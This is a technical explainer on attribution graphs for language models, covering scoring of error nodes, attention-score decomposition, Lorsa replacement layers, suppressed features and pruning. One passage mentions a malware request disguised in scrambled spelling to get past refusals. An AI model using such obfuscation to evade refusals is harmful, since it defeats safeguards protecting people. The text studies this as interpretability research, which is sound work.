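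Consider a graph with one token, two features, one output and three error nodes. Feature 1 receives 3 from the token and 1 from an error. Feature 2 receives 2 from feature 1 and 2 from an error. The output receives 6 from feature 2, 2 from feature 1 and 2 from an error. Converted into shares:

| Receiving node | From the token | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
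| Feature 1 | 0.75 | – | – | 0.25 |
| Feature 2 | – | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| Output | – | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The path from the token through feature 1 to the output has strength 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15. The longer path, which also passes through feature 2, has strength 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.225. The token's total influence on the output is the sum of the two, 0.375.

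In a real graph nobody can list the paths one by one, but a matrix can do the same job. Let $A$ now be the matrix of shares, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each source. $A$ contains all paths of one step, $A^2$ contains those of two steps, and so on. The influence matrix adds them all up:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because influence flows only forwards through the model, so no path can loop. In the example it ends with $A^3$. The entry of $B$ for a given target and source is the total influence of that source on that target, over every path.

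The important row of $B$ is the output's, which gives each node's influence on the output. In the example, feature 2 has an influence of 0.60, and feature 1 has 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.50. The three errors have influences of 0.20, 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 and 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125, a total of 0.625. Adding the token's 0.375 gives exactly 1, because every path back from the output ends at either a token or an error.

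### Two scores from the same graph

The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at the prompt tokens and reaches the output through features alone. In the example, that share is 0.375, the token's influence.

The completeness score looks at one node at a time. For each feature and for the output, it takes the share of inputs that do not come from errors, then averages these shares, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. Zhuo and colleagues specify that the output itself has a weight of 1. In the example:

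$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.80 + 0.60 \times 0.50 + 0.50 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.60 + 0.50} = \frac{1.475}{2.1} \approx 0.70$$

The same graph thus has a replacement score of 0.375 and a completeness score of 0.70. The scores differ because they measure different properties of a random trace backwards from the output. At each node, the trace moves to one input, chosen with probability equal to its share, and it stops when it reaches a token or an error. The replacement score is the probability that the trace ends at a token. The completeness score is the proportion of steps, over many traces, that do not land on an error.

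A trace can land on an error only once, because it stops there. If $R$ is the replacement score and $S$ is the average number of steps in a trace, then

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{1 - R}{S}$$

In the example, the average trace has 2.1 steps and 62.5% of traces end at an error, so completeness is 1 − 0.625/2.1, again about 0.70. Every trace has at least one step, so completeness cannot be lower than the replacement score, and longer traces widen the gap. A chain of well-explained intermediate features can raise completeness without making an analyst more likely to trace the output back to the prompt.

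Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving partial credit. This can suit an analyst who only wants to know which features directly promoted the word "Austin" and can tolerate an error three steps further back. The replacement score is more relevant to a claim about how the prompt led to the answer.

### Published scores

Ameisen and colleagues report scores for two attribution graphs of the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model completes with "telephone". They built one graph with a cross-layer transcoder and the other with a set of per-layer transcoders. The cross-layer transcoder and the per-layer set each have 10 million features in total.

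| Replacement | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| PLTs | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The two graphs have almost equal completeness scores. The formula above explains the large difference in the other score. It implies that an average backward trace takes about 2.0 steps in the CLT graph and 2.9 in the PLT graph. In both graphs, each step has roughly a one-in-five chance of landing on an error, so the longer PLT traces are more likely to hit one. This fits the argument that cross-layer features are useful because they shorten the chains.

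These figures come from one prompt, and the researchers had already removed minor nodes from both graphs. They normally count removed nodes as errors when scoring simplified graphs, so the full graphs may do better. But averages over their evaluation prompts show the same pattern. Switching from PLTs to a CLT helped most, while enlarging the dictionary helped a great deal at first and then progressively less.

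Zhuo and colleagues averaged the scores for Qwen3-8B-Base over 100 prompts, using the four CLTs whose reconstruction errors the previous section compared:

| Method | Active features per token | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with a sparsity penalty | 452 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK, same number in every layer | 360 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
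| TopK, one budget for all layers | 360 | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The best CLT has a completeness score of 0.902, so each step of a trace has about a one-in-ten chance of landing on an error. The average trace has about four steps, and 38% of traces never reach the prompt.

JumpReLU came second on both scores despite having by far the worst reconstruction error. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more routes around the errors. Comparing scores therefore means little unless the graphs have similar numbers of active features, so the two TopK rows provide the most informative comparison. Sharing the budget across layers raised the replacement score by 0.04, even though it reduced the reconstruction error by barely half a percentage point.

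Zhuo and colleagues chose prompts that were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. The model had to predict the next token correctly, but with a probability below about 82%. The token also had to be rare and could not have appeared earlier in the prompt, which excludes simple copying. They report only averages, so it is unclear how far the score for a single prompt might be from 0.617.

*CLT-Forge* reports higher scores for its CLTs on two smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95. Its example graph, for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. Its models, prompts and sparsity levels all differ from those of Zhuo and colleagues, so the gap between 0.8 and 0.617 does not show which CLT is better.

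### Closer outputs without a better graph

A replacement model that predicts the same tokens as the original may not produce better graphs. In the GPT-2 experiment in the previous section, fine-tuning brought the replacement's outputs closer to the original's but slightly lowered the replacement score.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a similar split with a much simpler replacement. They kept only the most active neurons of each MLP layer, around 50 per token, and switched off the rest. On Gemma 3 4B, the reconstruction error was at first above 100%, which is worse than always predicting the average output. After they trained one linear map to correct each layer's output, the neuron-based model's predictions were closer to the original model's than those of a transcoder-based model, although the neuron-based model still had a much higher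 reconstruction error.

The comparison is not entirely even, because they trained the linear map partly to match the model's predictions, an advantage that a transcoder trained only on reconstruction does not have. Still, the neurons were better at preserving behaviour and worse at reproducing the MLP outputs, so some of what transcoders reproduce must matter little for the predictions. Despite this, graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders at practical levels of sparsity. (They did not do worse than graphs from TopK transcoders.)

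Matching the output, matching the MLP activations and having a traceable graph are therefore separate results, and a paper that reports only one of them does not establish the other two.

### Why the scores do not measure understanding

The replacement score treats influence as explained once it passes through a feature node, whether or not anyone knows what the feature means. A score of 0.617 therefore doesn't mean that 62% of the model is understood. A graph made from all of a model's neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, as Shabalin and Piotrowski note, because nothing is missing from it, but it is as unreadable as the model itself.

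The features may also be partly a product of the training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeatedly trained transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting points and looked for features that recurred. Features with a close match in another run made up 30% of all feature activations in a transcoder with 32,000 features, and 14% in one with 1 million. The features that recurred were mostly near-copies of individual neurons. An unmatched feature could still be meaningful, since two dictionaries can divide the same concept differently. But the replacement score counts unmatched features in the same way as features that every run would find.

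Taking absolute values also discards the sign of each contribution. Suppose the error feeding the output in the worked example contributed −2 instead of 2. The output's total would fall from 10 to 6, but both scores would stay the same. In a real graph, large positive and negative contributions can cancel out almost completely and still dominate the shares. The scores measure how much passes through each route, not how much the output would change without it.

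The graph also treats attention patterns as constants, so its failure to explain them lowers neither score. Both scores describe the local replacement model, so they would not show whether the original model computes the same result by other means.

Ameisen and colleagues use the scores more modestly, to track improvements in their transcoders and to flag prompts on which the method does poorly. The scores work well for both purposes. A low replacement score is a good reason to distrust a trace, but even when a high score means there is a path to examine, that path may still be uninterpretable or wrong.

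### What the errors might contain

Researchers often call the unexplained part "dark matter". If it consists of rare concepts that the dictionary has no features for, larger dictionaries should gradually reduce it. If the model uses structure that a short list of features cannot express, a larger dictionary of the same kind will not reduce it much. The unexplained part might also be noise that does not affect the model's behaviour, in which case an analyst could ignore it.

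Ameisen and colleagues think missing concepts probably explain at least part of the error, since none of their dictionaries could have a feature for everything a model knows. The slow but steady decline in error with dictionary size, described in the previous section, is consistent with that explanation, but there may still be some error that no dictionary would remove.

The most detailed work on this question concerns sparse autoencoders rather than transcoders. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) used only a linear map to predict an autoencoder's error from the vector it was supposed to rebuild. This predicted about half of the error itself and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders mostly had difficulty with the same texts as smaller ones.

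Error from a missing concept would be this predictable, unlike random noise, because a concept that the model represents as a direction adds to the vector in a way that a linear map can detect. Rebuilding every feature slightly too weakly would also produce predictable error. Engels and colleagues found fewer unlearned features in the other half of the error, and they suggest that the autoencoder itself introduces some of it. That half still caused a proportional share of the damage when they inserted the autoencoder's output into the model.

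Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, caution that finding predictable structure in the error does not establish that there is a floor below which the error will not fall, or vice versa. The linear prediction therefore does not show that half of the error will vanish with a larger dictionary.

It is uncertain how far the autoencoder results apply to transcoders. A transcoder can detect every concept in its input and still get the layer's computation wrong, an error with no counterpart in an autoencoder.

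### Whether the errors matter to the model

The simplest way to find out whether errors are harmless is to delete them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which traces circuits through autoencoder features and treats the errors as nodes too. In one task, the model had to choose a verb that agrees with a distant subject, as in "The girl that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to be singular even though the nearest noun is plural. They replaced each error with its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. Removing the errors of the residual stream autoencoders badly disrupted the model, while removing the errors of those on the MLP and attention outputs did much less damage.

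This is less alarming for circuit tracing than it first seems, because the destructive errors were of a kind that transcoders do not have. An autoencoder on the residual stream has to rebuild everything the model has computed up to that layer, so once the error is removed, all later layers lose whatever the autoencoder missed. A transcoder replaces only what one MLP layer adds and leaves the rest of the stream untouched. The milder result for MLP outputs is the closer comparison, though it still concerns autoencoders.

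For transcoders themselves, the best evidence comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who ran their replacement model without corrections, in effect deleting every error at once. The replacement then agreed with the original model on only half of their deliberately difficult prompts. The errors as a whole are therefore not just noise. The experiment with pruned neurons suggests that some of them could still be, because it preserved the model's predictions while missing much of the variation in the MLP outputs.

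Training an autoencoder to reconstruct activations can fill much of its dictionary with features for variation that hardly matters. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison by Braun and colleagues in which one dictionary had 593 features for a single direction and another had 2, although the direction does almost nothing beyond the first token of a text. Similarly, the size of an error does not by itself show how much it matters, because a large error can have little effect and a small one can be decisive.

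Features can also be wrong when the error is small. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial data from 3,200 known directions, so that they could compare the learned features with the truth. Two types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variation, yet only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match among the learned features. The outcome depended heavily on the autoencoder's design, as a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting. Real models are not built like this artificial data, but the experiment shows that a dictionary can explain most of the variation with the wrong features. Influence in a graph can therefore pass through feature nodes, and count towards the replacement score, without those nodes corresponding to anything the model uses.

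### When the trace ends in errors

Error nodes dominated the graph for the malware request in scrambled spelling mentioned in the first section. The model refused the request, and Ameisen and colleagues found refusal-related features where its reply begins. They could not trace these features back to the request because the path stopped at the error nodes on the scrambled words.

The graph therefore does not show why the model refused. The model may have decoded the words and recognised a request for malware, or it may have reacted to the strange spelling, which is a sign that someone is trying to get around a restriction. A model that reacts only to the spelling might comply with a malware request disguised in more normal-looking text, and might refuse a harmless message full of typing errors.

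Ameisen and colleagues are not surprised by the failure, because the prompt was unlike typical text and transcoders imitate a model poorly on inputs far from their training data. Averages such as 0.617 are little help in predicting such failures, since Zhuo and colleagues tested the CLT on prompts from the same mixture of texts they had trained it on. Prompts meant to trick a model are often deliberately strange, so someone investigating one has to check the errors on that particular prompt.

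## Recovering what the graph omits by design: attention and suppressed features

Error nodes in an attribution graph mark where a trace is incomplete, but the graph also has two omissions that it does not mark. It does not show why the model attended to one token and not another, because the method fixes the attention patterns beforehand. It also leaves out every inactive feature, even if the model gave its answer only because that feature was inactive. Since 2025, researchers have found ways to recover some of the missing information about attention, though these methods introduce new errors. For inactive features, researchers still rely mainly on comparing pairs of prompts.

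### Where a head attends and what it copies

An attention head has two parts. The query-key (QK) circuit determines how much each token position takes from each earlier one, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what it takes. For a receiving position $q$ and a supplying position $k$, the head first computes a score (leaving out a constant scaling factor):

$$s_{qk} = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

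Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of trained weights. The head then converts the scores for all available positions into the weights of the attention pattern, which sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_{j \le q} e^{s_{qj}}}$$

Finally, it adds a weighted mixture of what the positions supply to the residual stream at $q$:

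$$\text{output}_q = \sum_{k \le q} \alpha_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k$$

The standard graph holds every attention weight $\alpha_{qk}$ fixed. It can show a concept moving from one position to another through $W_{OV}$, but it omits the influence of a feature that acted only by raising an attention score. In one graph by Ameisen and colleagues, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the word "National" has almost no influence on the result. They suspect that the word works mainly by changing where the model attends. Low influence in a graph is therefore not good evidence that a word was unimportant.

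Circuit-tracing methods commonly keep only the OV part of attention. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) builds graphs that are linear through the OV circuits and MLP layers, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* still freezes the attention patterns.

### Two graphs without the deciding step

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph strongly connects "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output "Sally". This is correct but explains very little, because it doesn't show why the model took information from that token rather than from a nearer one, such as "sad".

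Researchers already had a good idea of the answer, because transformers contain induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Here the current token is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed it earlier in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older methods could uncover this mechanism in small models, so their graph could count as a step backwards on this prompt.

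The second example is a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, with 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. Haiku answers "B". The graph attributes this to a feature for tokens that come after "(B)" and to a direct path from the letter itself. It shows that the model copied the letter B but omits the hard part of the question, which is how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

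Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. They proposed that the model first copies the letter B to the tokens of "1945", where the "correct answer" features are also active. The last position of the prompt then attends to whichever option has those features and picks up the letter stored there. They also considered that the model might give the letter and the year a shared internal tag and use it to attend to the letter directly. The two explanations differ in why the model attends where it does, so the graph could not be used to tell them apart.

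### Splitting a score into pairs of features

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic explain attention scores with the same features that make up the rest of the graph. They write each residual stream vector as a sum of active features, a constant bias $b$ and an error $\epsilon$ for whatever the features miss:

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i d_i + b + \epsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a'_j d_j + b + \epsilon_k$$

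Each $d$ is a feature's direction, and $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the activations at the two positions. Since the score multiplies the two vectors, it multiplies the two sums:

$$s_{qk} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a'_j \left(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } \epsilon$$

Each term corresponds to a pair of features, one on the query side (the receiving position) and one on the key side (the supplying position). The terms add up exactly to the score, so an analyst can sort them by size and examine the largest.

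There are too many terms for anyone to look through, so an analyst first needs to know which heads and positions mattered for the output. With 200 active features on each side, one head has 200 × 200 = 40,000 feature pairs for a single pair of positions. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, which makes 8.4 million terms per head, and even GPT-2 small has 144 heads.

Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate head loadings, which divide each connection in the graph among the attention heads that carried it. This is difficult in a transcoder graph, where a connection can span many layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information at each layer can pass through any one of them or bypass them all, which makes 13 options. Over ten layers that gives $13^{10}$ routes, about 138 billion, not counting the different token positions along the way.

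To avoid this, they replaced the transcoders in these graphs with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer. They drew connections only between neighbouring layers, so that no connection can pass through more than one head in a row. With this change, the steps through MLP layers are no longer linear, and that linearity was what had made transcoders attractive. They had to approximate these steps with gradients, and the approximation may hold only for the prompt in question.

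The attention a position receives also depends on the scores of the other positions. Suppose a head can attend to only two positions, with scores of 4 and 1. The first receives about 95% of the attention. If the second score rises to 4, the first position's share drops to 50%, although its score and the feature pairs behind it are unchanged. To explain why a head attended to "Sally", an analyst may therefore need to know what kept the scores of other tokens low. The calculation includes negative terms at every position, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. In many models, scores also depend on the distance between tokens, which the features do not capture.

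### What the pairs explained in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carried the name to the end seem to attend to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. Earlier in the text, a second set of heads had already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. Their attention scores came mostly from "first name" features on "Sally" matching features on "Aunt" for titles that precede a name. Together, the two steps are a more detailed version of the induction mechanism that researchers had expected.

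Kamath and colleagues tested the first step by weakening the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the QK circuits of the relevant heads. The name was still available to copy, but Haiku stopped repeating it and predicted generic names for aunts, which is strong evidence that these features directed the attention. The researchers had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending, so a short list of important heads can make a mechanism look less redundant than it is.

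The method also explained how the model found the option it had marked as correct in the multiple-choice question. The heads that moved the letter B had high scores for tokens with "correct answer" features, and higher ones when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers suppressed those features on option B and added them to A or C, and they regard the results as confirming this. But they could not find out how the "correct answer" features had arisen, so the new graph does not explain how the model knew the year. The inputs seem to be features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for the question's wording, but error nodes hide how information passed between them.

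Even with perfectly labelled features, a standard graph can fail to show why a model gives an answer. For example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both graphs trace the answer back to broadly similar features on the word "banana", so they don't clearly show why the answers differ. The difference was in which attention heads attended to "banana". One set, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, did so when the colour fitted, and a set of discordance heads did so when it did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

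The researchers had expected Haiku to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. The same heads seemed to check sums. For "18+5=23?", the heads responded to a match between the 5 and a feature for numbers five apart, and again there was no clear sign that the model had calculated 23 first.

These are a few case studies on one model, and the team presents them as first attempts. The heads are named for what they did on these prompts. The developers of HeadVis, a tool for visualising attention heads, warn on the Transformer Circuits Thread that a head can behave quite differently on a broad range of texts than on a specific dataset.

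*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reduces the number of terms by dividing the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable components. Because the score is linear in the query, it equals the sum of the components' contributions plus an unexplained remainder. This remainder can be measured for each head, which a sorted list of pairs does not allow by itself. The paper's examples are heads that select items by category and heads that link an entity to its attributes.

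### Replacing the attention layers too

A more ambitious solution is to train a sparse model to imitate attention layers, as transcoders imitate MLP layers. One reason to try this is that a single behaviour may be spread over several heads, while each head takes part in several behaviours. Researchers call this attention superposition. Where it occurs, the QK circuit of any one head explains only part of the behaviour and may mislead.

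Anthropic's early attempts had mixed results. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe an imitation layer with many simple heads, some of which were interpretable. They could not solve its training problems, and they call all their results preliminary.

Their multitoken transcoders worked better. Each feature reads from one token and writes to another through a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. With 100,000 such features for an 18-layer model, they found many clear patterns, including a feature that attends to surprising items in a list. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, which supports the idea of attention superposition. But multitoken transcoders reuse the original model's attention patterns, so they cannot explain why the model attends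 where it does.

To avoid comparing every pair of features, Jermyn and colleagues tried pairing each query-side feature with just one key-side feature. With 200 features per side, this leaves 200 terms instead of 40,000. In its simplest form, where each feature is a single direction, the method did not easily reproduce the original attention patterns with a reasonable number of active features. Nearly all of the reconstruction came from about a thousand induction features, and adding more features did not improve it. They suspect that attention may not break down into one-to-one matches.

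He, Wang and colleagues (2025), of the OpenMOSS group at Fudan University, ran into a similar obstacle in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. The paper introduces Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active on each token. Each head writes in a single direction, as a transcoder feature does. The researchers wanted the QK circuits to be equally simple, but performance dropped considerably when they reduced the circuits' dimensions. They therefore kept each QK circuit as large as those in the original layer and shared it across a group of 64 or 128 heads.

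| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Lorsa has eight times as many parameters as the attention it replaces. For the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 16 billion parameters, twice as many as the whole model has but far fewer than the 94 billion in the cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B.

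In Pythia, He and colleagues recovered several previously described kinds of attention head, including induction heads and heads that continue a sequence. About a quarter of the units they found were spread over more than one original head. In Llama, they found heads that fetch numbers for arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads respond to the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Another three heads identify 62 in the same way.

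An automated test on Pythia compared how easy Lorsa heads and autoencoder features were to interpret. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15, so replacing attention does not seem to make the units harder to interpret. The shared QK circuits are a greater concern, because heads with separate outputs may not have separate explanations for where they attend. Early attempts by He et al. also failed to find Lorsa heads that work together through their QK circuits. The Aunt Sally mechanism depends on this kind of interaction, since one head marks "Sally" as an aunt's name and a later head uses the mark to find the name.

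Lorsa and autoencoders trained on the same attention layers make large errors on the same tokens, and those errors point in similar directions, so both tools may be missing the same things. Most Lorsa heads were also inactive, which wastes much of the computation. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes part of this inactivity to random starting values. An attention layer's output uses only some of the available dimensions, and heads that start outside them may never become useful. When each head started within the dimensions used by the original layer, there were far fewer dead parameters and reconstruction improved.

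OpenMOSS has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls Complete Replacement Models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes how users can generate graphs from these models for the open-weight Qwen3-1.7B. Attention units have their own nodes, and selecting one shows the features and feature pairs that contributed most to where it attends. People outside the large laboratories can therefore investigate why the model attended to a token without building the software themselves.

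The combination has two imperfect imitations per layer, while an ordinary transcoder graph has one. Kamath and colleagues tried multitoken transcoders and, separately, autoencoders on the attention outputs. In both cases, error built up across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions, so they decided against replacing attention in their graphs. OpenMOSS uses a different design and a much smaller model than Haiku, so error need not build up the same way there.

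### When a feature matters because it is inactive

Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps determine whether the model answers a question about a person or declines. In this circuit, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. When the question names Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are suppressed and the model answers, but they stay active for the invented name Michael Batkin.

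A graph for the Jordan prompt cannot show this, because the suppressed features have no nodes in it. To see what is lost, suppose that a "can't answer" feature becomes active when its score exceeds 1, and that the form of the question adds 5 to the score. The features for Michael Jordan then subtract 7, which leaves −2, and the feature stays off. Nothing subtracts from the score for Michael Batkin, so it remains at 5. (These numbers are invented.)

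Neither graph contains the whole mechanism, because the Jordan graph omits the suppressed "can't answer" feature and the Batkin graph omits the features that suppress it. An analyst who compares the prompts can identify the "can't answer" feature from the Batkin prompt and add it to the Jordan graph by hand, which makes the connection of −7 visible.

Ameisen and colleagues did this with several pairs of prompts, each pairing a known name with an unknown one, and focused on features active in at least one prompt of every pair. Using several pairs helps exclude accidental differences. For example, "Jordan" is also the name of a country, so a single comparison with "Batkin" could turn up geographical features unrelated to whether the model recognises the person.

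The weakness of this approach is that the analyst has to know what to compare. Choosing a known and an unknown name already assumes that familiarity matters. If a model invents facts about a real but obscure person, something may have switched off the "can't answer" features by mistake, and a comparison with an unknown name could reveal it. But if the relevant feature is inactive in both prompts, the comparison will miss it. Ameisen and colleagues point out that adding inactive features on the basis of a hypothesis gives up part of the method's main advantage, its ability to reveal mechanisms nobody had thought of.

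Searching without a hypothesis is hard because a large transcoder has tens of millions of inactive features on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that are "one ablation away" from being active, by switching off active features and recording which inactive ones turn on. For the 20-token prompt in the Qwen3-8B example, testing each active feature node separately would take about 7,200 runs. The search would also miss any feature that two others suppress, if either alone is enough to keep it off.

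An analyst can also look for suppression in the transcoder's fixed weights, which include negative connections whether or not a feature is active. However, many of these weights are interference, meaning connections that play no real part in the model's behaviour. Filtering out interference by keeping only connections between features that are often active together would also discard the suppressive connections, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time. In their later review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues still list identifying important suppressive connections as an open question.

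## Simplifying and labelling the graph

An attribution graph leaves out part of the computation but is still far too large to read. An algorithm prunes it by a fixed rule, but labelling and merging the remaining features depend on judgement and can take hours for a single prompt.

### Removing what has little influence

Consider again a 20-token prompt on Qwen3-8B, with about 10 active features per layer at each token. A feature can influence any feature in a later layer at the same position or a later one. The number of possible connections between features is therefore

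$$\frac{36 \times 35}{2} \times \frac{20 \times 21}{2} \times 10^2 \approx 13 \text{ million}$$

The first factor is the number of layer pairs, the second is the number of position pairs, and the third is the number of feature pairs for each combination.

Most of these connections hardly affect the output. The pruning algorithm by Ameisen and colleagues ranks the nodes by their total influence on the output over all paths, which is the quantity behind the replacement score. It keeps the top nodes until they account for 80% of the influence of all nodes added together. It then ranks the connections between these nodes by

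$$\text{score}_{s \to t} = A_{ts} \times \text{influence}_t$$

where $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. The algorithm keeps the connections that make up 98% of the total score. A connection that supplies almost all of a feature's input still scores low if that feature barely matters for the output.

In the worked example from the section on building a graph, the influences of all nodes add up to 2.1, and 80% of that is 1.68. Feature 2 (0.60), feature 1 (0.50) and the token (0.375) together reach 1.475. Adding the next node, an error with an influence of 0.30, would take the sum past the limit, so the algorithm stops. The simplified graph contains no errors, although 62.5% of the influence on the output came from them. A pruned graph can look more complete than it is, which is why Ameisen and colleagues count removed nodes as errors when they score it.

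With the default settings, pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 connections. That would reduce the Qwen3 example to about 800 nodes and 26,000 connections, still too many to take in at once. Analysts can prune further, at a price. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for one prompt that their 18-layer model completes with an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
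|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 0.04. Cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node removed. There is no natural stopping point in these numbers. The researchers call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths in a graph of readable size.

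A sparser transcoder would also produce a smaller graph, but in the GPT-2 tests mentioned in the section on training, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues got better results by training with five to ten times too many active features and pruning the excess. A likely reason is that training limits the features before anyone has chosen an output to trace, whereas pruning can discard those irrelevant to that output. However, transcoders that needed very heavy pruning also gave worse graphs in the same tests.

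### Labelling features from example texts

Analysts work out what a feature means by reading snippets of text on which it is active. Ameisen and colleagues show the snippets that activate it most, some that activate it more weakly, and the output tokens it directly promotes or suppresses. Features that respond to or promote one particular word are easy to label. For the more abstract features in the middle layers, analysts also look at the other features connected to them. The team sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable.

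Example texts can also mislead people, and arithmetic is a rare case where their labels can be checked thoroughly. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers from 0 to 99. There are only 10,000 such problems, so they could run them all and plot when each feature was active. The plots revealed many mistakes in the labels they had written from example texts. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", for example, but it was actually active when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9.

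The two labels are easy to confuse because adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 always gives a sum ending in 5, so the snippets fit both. A problem such as 17 + 28 would distinguish them, because its sum also ends in 5 but its numbers end in 7 and 8. The labels place the feature at different stages of the calculation, before or after the last digit of the sum is known. The researchers also had trouble telling whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or whether those inputs were just common in the texts.

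For most subjects, such as harmful requests, researchers cannot check a feature's label by plotting the feature over every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling to be much worse in these cases, with dozens of slightly different refusal features to distinguish. They also say that their labels are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active. Even so, they found that imperfect labels were enough to reveal significant structure in the graphs.

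### One concept spread over many features

A transcoder may also have no single feature for the concept an analyst is looking for. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". A general feature for saying "during" should have been active on all twelve, but each candidate they found was active on only some.

Researchers call this feature splitting. The individual features may still be meaningful, for instance if each covers a different kind of context in which "during" comes next. But analysts usually want a more general explanation. A related problem, feature absorption, occurs when specific features take over cases that a general one should cover. The result can be a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

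The "during" features became less general as the transcoder grew. A larger dictionary leaves less of the model's computation in the errors but divides what it captures into narrower features. Several groups have proposed dictionaries that hold both general and specific features, which might ease this tradeoff.

Splitting can also obscure what the original model does. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as features for the rhyme itself. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues can't yet tell whether the models combine several rough rules or the transcoder has broken one rule into parts.

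### Merging features into groups

Analysts deal with splitting by merging nodes into feature groups, which the papers call supernodes. In the previous section's graph for the acronym "DAG", three features are active on the word "Digital". They respond to different spellings and contexts of the word, but these differences don't matter here, because the acronym uses only the word's first letter and all three features promote the same later features. Treating them as one unit makes the graph easier to read without losing anything relevant to this prompt.

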